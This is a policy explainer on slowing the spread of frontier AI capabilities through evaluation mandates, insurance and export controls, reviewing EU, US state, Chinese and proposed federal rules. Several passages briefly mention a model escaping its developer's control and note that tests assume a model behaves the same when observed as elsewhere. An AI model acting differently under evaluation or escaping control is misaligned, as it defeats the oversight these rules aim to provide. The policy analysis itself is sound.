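# Limiting the spread of capable AI systems: evaluation mandates, insurance obligations and export controls

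## How capable AI systems spread, and where policy can slow them

The diffusion of an AI capability is its spread from the company that first develops it to other developers, users and states. The capability might be finding security holes in software, or guiding a novice through laboratory work on a dangerous pathogen. Governments that want to slow diffusion without stopping the companies that build AI have three main instruments. An evaluation mandate requires a developer to have a model tested for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before anyone outside the company can use it. An insurance obligation requires the developer to insure against harm the model might cause. Export controls restrict which foreign buyers may obtain the chips that developers need. The United States also briefly applied them to models in June 2026.

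Evaluation mandates, insurance obligations and export controls mainly target frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. How much these policies can achieve depends on how capabilities spread and how quickly they become cheap to reproduce.

### Compute, chips and weights

A language model consists of many billions of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's text. Training is the search for good values for the weights. The developer runs huge amounts of text and practice problems through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the training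 compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Laws usually define a frontier model by its training compute, because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests what the model can do.

Ordinary processors are far too slow for such a run, so developers buy specialised AI chips in enormous numbers. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

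All this spending produces a file that can be copied for almost nothing. Anyone with the file and enough chips to run it has the model. Serving one user takes a tiny fraction of the hardware used for training, so a capability that only a handful of companies could create can spread widely.

### Five routes to a capability

Most people who use a frontier model pay for access through an app or an API (a channel through which a customer's software sends requests), while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that paid access lets the developer charge users, add safeguards against misuse, and intervene when something goes wrong.

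Developers give up that control when they publish a model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, because they cannot recall the weights afterwards. Outside researchers can then study the model in detail, but other people can also try to remove its safeguards. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index.

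Capable AI systems can also spread through theft. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as parties that might try to steal model weights.

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers some of the stronger model's ability. This takes longer than a break-in but doesn't require one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which was distilled from the language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Because distillation uses a model's outputs, anyone with paid access can attempt it, so a developer that sells access to its model is also selling training material, even if it doesn't want to.

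The last route is independent development, in which another company or state buys chips, hires researchers and trains its own model. The first developer cannot close this route by being cautious, because the newcomer needs nothing from it. The newcomer does benefit from knowing that such a model is possible and from any methods that have leaked or been published.

### What the instruments restrict, and what they leave running

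The three instruments affect different stages of the spread of AI systems. An evaluation mandate can delay paid access and open-weight publication, along with any distillation that depends on the model being on sale. An insurance obligation makes risky deployments more expensive for the developer if the insurer prices the danger properly. Chip export controls restrict the hardware other developers need, so they mainly affect independent development and, to a lesser degree, anyone who has downloaded or stolen weights and wants to run them at scale.

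Evaluation mandates, insurance obligations and export controls work "while developers continue to build" in the sense that none of them forbids training. Unless the law adds further restrictions, a developer whose model fails an evaluation may keep using it internally, including for AI research, and start building its successor. An insured developer may build any model whose premiums it can afford. Controls on foreign chip sales do not limit how many chips a domestic laboratory can buy.

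*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between policies that affect which systems companies develop and policies that affect how those systems spread. It adds that both become less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows, and that both hinder good uses along with bad ones.

A pause restricts development. It would stop developers from training more capable models for a fixed term or until some safety condition holds, and followers would narrow the gap with the leading laboratory in the meantime. A limit on access lets companies keep developing more capable models internally, so the gap between what the leading laboratory has and what the public may use can grow. Which policy is preferable depends on the risk of most concern. A limit on access directly addresses the risk that terrorists or criminals will get hold of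 a dangerous tool. It does little about the risk that a developer will lose control of its own system, because that danger is already present inside the company.

Pilz and colleagues discuss a proposal for leading developers to pause together when they meet a capability too dangerous to pursue. They judge that this would probably work only while few actors could reach that capability. A long pause would require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and even then it might fail.

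### Why any limit is temporary

The reason is that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues set this out in a small formal model. A sum of money *i* buys a quantity of compute *b*, at a rate that depends on the price and speed of hardware: *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). That compute yields a performance *p*, at a rate that depends on the quality of the algorithms: *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Put together,

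*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

As chips and algorithms improve, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more actors can afford a given capability each year (the access effect). A given investment also buys more performance over time (the performance effect), which benefits all developers, including the richest.

The paper illustrates the two effects with three actors: a large investor that pushes the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate training budget, and an individual. At the start, none of them can train a model with some capability X. The large investor can after one round of efficiency gains, the secondary actor after a second, and the individual after a third. By then the large investor has moved well past X and has more advanced capabilities that the others lack.

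Dangerous capabilities will mostly appear first among a few large developers, which a government can find and supervise. Later, many actors it cannot supervise will be able to obtain the same capabilities. Pilz and colleagues note that specialised biological models are an exception to the first pattern, because they could be dangerous without being large. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year.

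The paper's evidence is now old. It reported that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, and that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for such classifiers every nine months. Later estimates for language models show faster progress but are much less certain. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, halving roughly every three and a half months, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50× a year. The safety report cites a 2024 study that put it at 2× to 6×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bases its higher estimate on the model that has used the least training compute so far to reach each level of capability.

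For simplicity, the 2023 model held each actor's spending constant, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year, which extends the leader's advantage. The model also assumed that all actors had equal access to better algorithms, which Pilz and colleagues already doubted because frontier developers had largely stopped publishing their methods by 2023.

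*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. One was the move to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Ho reports that in the study's experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, someone training on a small budget benefits less from each year's progress than the headline rates suggest, and the access effect would be slower for individuals than for well-funded companies. Ho is cautious about relying on this because the experiments stop around 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³.

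Falling compute requirements also weaken any rule that sets its threshold in FLOP. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If training efficiency improves tenfold each year, a developer could produce an equally capable model a year later with 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the law. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that regulators must keep lowering the threshold, and that training moves onto clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If one consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

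### The price of using a model

Training cost determines who can make a model. The cost of running one is also falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that this price fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

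The price of a given level of performance falls fastest in the first months after a model first reaches it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium until competitors arrive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates ranging from about 3× to 1,000× a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Market prices also reflect what companies choose to charge, so they are a loose guide to the underlying cost.

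A better measure of diffusion is how soon a frontier capability runs on hardware that a person can own, because people can then use the model without going through a seller. Using data to August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single top-end gaming chip costing under $2,500 matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, since developers of small open-weight models are more likely to tune them to the benchmarks.

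### How much time a limit buys

A simple formula gives the time before the next actor can afford to train a model with a given capability. Let *C* be the cost of training it today, *B* the most that the next actor can spend, and *r* the factor by which the cost falls each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*r*ᵗ. Setting this equal to *B* and solving gives

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*).

We estimate *r* by multiplying two published trends. Software progress reduces the number of operations a capability requires by about 10× a year, on Ho's estimate. Better chips reduce the price of each operation, and Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these give an *r* of roughly 15× a year. Ho's range of 2× to 50× for software progress gives a range of about 3× to 75× for *r*.

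Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today. The table gives the years until three other actors could afford to match it.

| Budget of the next actor | Cost falls 3× a year | Cost falls 15× a year | Cost falls 75× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $10 million | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| $10,000 | 10.5 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

The wait grows only with the logarithm of what the next actor must pay. If that cost falls 15-fold a year, a policy that doubles it, say by forcing the actor onto worse chips, adds ln 2 / ln 15 of a year, or about three months. Making the training ten times as expensive adds ten months. The table overstates the waits in one respect, because it assumes budgets stay fixed. If the actor with $10 million raised its spending 3.5-fold a year, as frontier developers have, its wait would shrink from twenty months to fourteen.

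Roodman and Bye's 13× applies to the price customers pay to use an already trained model, so it doesn't belong in this calculation, although it happens to be close to 15×.

The formula also covers only independent development. On the central estimate, a person with $10,000 would have to wait more than four years to train such a model, but Epoch's gaming-chip comparison shows people running models at home within a year of the frontier reaching the same quality. They can do this because a richer developer trained the model and published the weights. Individuals therefore usually gain a capability when another developer releases a model, and a calculation based on their own budgets will greatly overstate how long that capability stays out of reach.

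### The adaptation buffer

If a limit only delays the spread of a capability, its value depends on how people use the delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. During this time, a society knows what is coming and can build defences. Toner's examples include reworking the security of power grids and other critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment.

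The idea rests on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems at a given time, which always require vast numbers of chips. A fixed-capability target covers a specific ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, and the cost of building a system with that ability only goes down. Toner considers export controls useless for preventing someone from assembling eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing the number of players who can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier model requires. Toner compares the fixed-capability case to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of soil.

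The three instruments mostly lengthen the buffer by delaying its end, the date at which a capability becomes widely available. Recognising sooner that a capability is on its way also lengthens the buffer, by bringing its start forward, and testing can help with this even when it blocks nothing. OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that capability had already started.

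Pilz and colleagues warn that the buffer may also start late, because without rigorous testing some dangerous capabilities will be discovered only after a model is broadly available. If the developer has released the weights by then, no buffer remains. They also doubt that extra time helps defenders equally in every field. Leading developers can use their stronger models to find and patch software flaws before weaker models exploit them, but in biotechnology the attacker may keep the advantage however good the defender's model is. Toner would rather use the buffer to build defences than guard access indefinitely, but is not confident that it will be long enough if several new threats arrive within a few years of one another.

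## How a pre-deployment evaluation requirement works

An evaluation mandate can give early warning that a model has a dangerous capability and keep that model off the market while people prepare. Most existing rules provide only the warning, because of how their drafters decided a few details.

### The parts of a mandate

Legislators have to decide which developers and models a mandate covers. Many laws add a revenue or spending test to the usual compute threshold to exempt small companies, but this also exempts a well-funded start-up with a huge cluster and few customers. A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but the model would have to be tested first to determine whether the mandate covers it.

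The rule also needs to specify what triggers an evaluation. Selling access to a model or publishing its weights nearly always counts. Lawmakers differ on whether to count early access for selected customers, updates to a model already on sale, and a developer's internal use of an unreleased model.

The tester may be the developer, a private firm or a government body. The tester's access to the model matters as much as who employs them. A tester using the ordinary paid service sees the model with its safeguards on, while one with access to the weights, training records and developer's staff can find out what the model does without those safeguards.

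A government can write the standard into public regulations or keep it classified. It can also leave developers to write their own. Each developer's document, usually called a safety framework, sets out the risks it tests for and what the developer will do if it finds them.

The last two choices, how long the tester has and what follows a bad result, determine whether the rule can delay a model's release. If the developer may release the model once a legal time limit has passed, the delay ends at the latest when testing finishes or the limit expires, whichever comes first. If the tester needs longer than the limit, the model can go on sale before testing is finished. If the developer must wait for approval, the delay lasts until the tester has finished and the developer has fixed any problems found, so it may be permanent. If a bad result only obliges the developer to publish it, the model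 can go on sale as soon as the report is out, even if the law has a low threshold, an independent tester and a strict standard.

### Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold. It must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and reduce the risks it finds. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk. They bring in independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before putting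 it on the market.

The developer does not have to wait for a reply to that report. The Commission's powers apply afterwards. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall works if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but it can't retrieve weights that others have downloaded.

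California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require outside evaluation, and developers may publish the summary on the day they release the model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

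New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, forbade large developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition, which was the only provision in either state's law that could have kept a model off the market. The amended act requires large developers to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and sets penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

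*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus among regulators that developers should be required to implement and publish safety frameworks. This requirement helps outsiders see what a company has promised, but the developer still sets the standard and decides whether to release the system.

### China's filing system

China requires official acceptance before the public can use a service. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, anyone offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion, regardless of size, must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard calls for providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and to sample the model's answers, at least 90% of which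 must be acceptable. The measures set no deadline for officials to finish their review.

In the best-known early case, Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public five and a half months later, at the end of August. The wait was partly due to unfinished rules. Approvals then became routine. By the end of 2024, the regulator had counted 302 filed services, 238 of them from that year, or about twenty a month. So a mandate that lets a regulator block releases need not halt an industry, even one with many small providers.

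The Chinese figures are much less informative about dangerous capabilities. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and privacy, so a model could score well on them and still be very good at finding security holes. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

### Executive Order 14409

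The United States has no federal law requiring tests before release. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level after consulting other officials. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

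The same order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days. Unusually, this access comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together and who get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. General release comes later, at a time the order doesn't specify. A developer that follows the whole sequence therefore gives defenders a head start, which is a small-scale version of the adaptation buffer.

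But the order sets no consequence for a bad result, and it expressly rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, lists possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations.

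The framework that followed in August 2026 remains unpublished. The order gives the maximum review period, but outsiders do not know the threshold or what officials do when they are concerned about a model.

| Rule | Covered | Trigger | Tester | Standard | Time for testing | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Sale or release in the EU | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Developer's own criteria, under the Code | No official review period | Fines; Commission can require withdrawal |
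| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶; more duties above $500 million revenue | Deployment | Developer | Developer's own framework | None | Publication; penalties for breaking the law or the framework |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Deployment | Developer | Developer's own framework | None | Much as in California |
| China's interim measures | Public generative AI services that can influence opinion | Launch to the public in China | Provider, then the regulator | Published, mostly about content | No limit in the measures | The service cannot open |
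| US Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Release to trusted partners | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Classified | Up to 30 days | None specified |

### Whether release already needs approval

No American developer formally needs permission to release a model, though it is harder to establish whether that holds in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in passing in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The Congressional Research Service records that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers that saw this happen have good reason not to treat the 30-day review as optional.

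The present arrangement relies on pressure backed by a credible threat rather than on licensing. A licensing law would specify what a company has to show, who decides and how to appeal. For now, a developer can only infer these things from how officials have treated it and its rivals, and the officials can change their minds.

The administration has since added a second layer of voluntary commitments through its AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which was unveiled in October (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). In September, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) had signed an accord with the White House with four commitments but no dates. They agreed dates with the SI Force in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will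 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The deadline applies only to hiring the auditor. The audit itself has no completion date, and none of the five commitments requires a release to wait for the auditor's findings. In the terms used above, *L* is undefined, and the commitments state no consequence for a bad result.

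According to an Associated Press report, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a White House office recently asked officials at CAISI, the government's nominally independent AI testing centre, to report to it informally. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and was founded as the AI Safety Institute. It is now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (sometimes abbreviated CAISSI).

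### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Several members of Congress want to replace these arrangements with a statute. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It sorts them into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and each tier carries the duties of the one below it.

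| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report by the day of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an independent verification organisation |

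A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier, so one that had spent $10 billion but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Under the bill, the official in charge, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, can raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. This is odd because the compute threshold should come down over time as compute requirements fall.

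An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body, licensed by the state, that assesses whether a developer keeps risk acceptably low. To get a licence under the bill, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit an adequate plan for its assessments. The developer must give its IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The under secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turn out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The bill shields licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except for wilful misconduct, so unlike an insurer, an IVO that badly misjudges a model risks its licence but very little of its money.

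Supporters think a market of competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that legislators who try to write perfect, permanent rules will fail, and that verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes will do better.

The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is broadly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The standard therefore allows a very useful model to carry more risk than a trivial one. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

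At least once every six months, the IVO sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether this response is enough. By day 30, the developer sends the government a summary with the IVO's opinion attached and publishes a redacted version of the report.

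The developer can keep selling the model throughout. Assessments take place on fixed dates regardless of releases, so a new model can come out between two of them. If the IVO concludes that the new model's capabilities undermine the previous report, it must send a supplementary one within seven days. The under secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time. The section on IVOs sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers that fail to hire an IVO, withhold access or miss a filing, but none for getting a poor assessment.

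Under the July bill, only a separate emergency power can stop a model. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary may suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use, with or without such a referral. The decision does not require the under secretary's agreement, and it also covers modified versions of the same weights unless the secretary provides otherwise. Regular inspections carry no power to hold a model back, so the bill provides no way to stop one that is worrying but not an imminent danger.

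The assessments would also start late. Officials would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and the duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after they licensed the first IVO with capacity to take on clients. If the bill were enacted in January 2027, the first compulsory assessment might well take place in the second half of 2028.

### The December bills

According to Hashim and colleagues, there were three serious proposals by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime and give the government power to block a dangerous model.

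The revised FRONTIER Act keeps the IVOs and is the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July version, has not formally joined the revised one.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It also relies on IVOs, but it is a licensing law, so a developer can't release an advanced model until it is approved. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore delay the release, whereas under a fixed deadline the model would be released before testing was complete. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere.

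The SAFE AI draft has the most extensive testing requirements of the three bills. In an outline released on 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had promised civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the secretary of commerce could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, so the draft is the only one of the three bills that covers the pace of development as well as deployment. Maloy is a Republican from Utah, and Hashim and colleagues count SAFE as the only bipartisan bill of the three.

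They rate it the strongest and think its biggest problem is delay. The secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, it would fall about thirtyfold in that time.

None of the December bills would override stronger state laws, a quick reversal from earlier drafts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year bar on state laws about model development in the Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded FRONTIER. The July version of FRONTIER would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) covers a Senate draft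 that combined a power to block models with an override of state laws. A coalition of advocacy groups objected to this kind of trade in a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked the Senate for binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

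Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the leaked text. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it to the department. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

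The numbers resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure places a much heavier burden on the government. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for a blocking order, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm the order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require it to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

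Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This is a serious weakness in any scheme where the developer picks the tester, and it is why the July FRONTIER text makes licences hard to get and possible to lose. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

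A judge is the usual protection against an official who acts on a grudge or poor evidence, which is a relevant concern for Anthropic because the administration suspended its model in June. FRONTIER gives its emergency power to one cabinet member. However, a court starting from nothing would have to learn a technical case that the government's own testers may have needed weeks to assemble, while the alleged risk is imminent. Interim orders followed by quick judicial review would protect developers with less delay. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

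OpenAI's current position is less specific than Anthropic's. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing powerful frontier models, according to CSIS. In December 2026 its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of the future, according to Hashim and colleagues. Both companies have signed the White House accord and so accept external auditors in principle. Neither has accepted that a government body should be able to refuse a release on its own authority, and Anthropic's draft would specifically prevent this.

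### Objections and replies

Executive Order 14409 can be criticized for letting the NSA both help develop the classified benchmark and, through its director, decide which models are covered. Because the benchmark is secret, developers cannot check these decisions against a published rule, and outsiders cannot tell whether two companies were treated the same. Political pressure would also be hard to detect, so CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House is more troubling than it would be under an open standard.

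Keeping the test questions secret helps prevent developers from training their models to do well or badly on them, and keeps a collection of difficult hacking tasks away from hackers. These reasons justify hiding the questions, but they are weaker arguments for hiding the pass mark. The order lets officials share assessments with developers. A government could also publish the pass mark and how it chose it, while keeping the tests classified, and have a second body review the decisions.

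Another objection is that a model could ship before testing is finished if the rules allow release once the review period expires. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a markup of a policy blueprint with such a release gate, concludes that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". For the requirement to have real force, the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

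Developers object that without a deadline, an understaffed agency could delay a product indefinitely, which is a fair worry about MONITOR's approach. One compromise is a deadline that officials can extend for stated reasons, with the model held back in the meantime. Giving the agency more money would do more to prevent delays. The institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, with so few, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing. That favours SAFE's embedded evaluators over IVOs, at least until the number of frontier developers grows.

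Industry groups also worry about secrets. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the trade association NetChoice warns that the bill's auditing and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets and private records at risk. FRONTIER's July text partly addresses this concern by allowing security protocols for IVOs and redactions in published reports, and by exempting the reports from freedom of information requests. But a government office holding sensitive details about every leading model could still become a target for spies, a risk the Congressional Research Service also raises about the executive order.

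The most common complaint is that mandates delay developers and let competitors get ahead. The executive order opens with a commitment not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The setback from a fixed-length hold is fairly easy to estimate. Thirty days is about a quarter of the four months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The developer loses a month of sales, and possibly some customers to a rival that the rule does not cover. It does not lose a month of research, because it can keep using the model internally, and competitors cannot distil the model during that month because they have no access to it. An open-ended approval process could set developers back much further. So could a mandate that covers internal use, as the SAFE draft would, because a developer that is not allowed to run its newest model cannot use it to build the next one.

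## What evaluations can and cannot establish before release

Every evaluation mandate assumes that testers can tell within a few weeks whether a model is too dangerous to release. Testers observe how the model performs on tasks they chose, using tools they built, but regulators want to know what the model's most determined users could do with it over the following year. Test results support a prediction about those users only if the tasks resemble the dangerous ones, the testers try about as hard as an attacker would, and the model behaves the same way during testing as it would elsewhere.

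A model's success in a test is much stronger evidence than its failure. A model that breaks into a well-defended network clearly has that ability, but if it fails, the testers know only that it did not succeed with their prompts and in the time they had. Most decisions to release a model are based on failures of this kind.

Rare behaviour is hard to rule out. Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction *p* of its runs. The probability that *n* independent runs include no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when *p* is more than about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean runs, testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, a million customer sessions would include about 3,000 harmful ones. The calculation also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use, but attackers look for requests that the testers never tried.

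### Capability, safeguards and conduct

Testers try to find out what a model can do, whether its safeguards prevent misuse, and how it behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. Each question needs separate tests, because a very capable model can be well guarded, and a model that criminals can't use to cause harm can still be unreliable when it works on its own.

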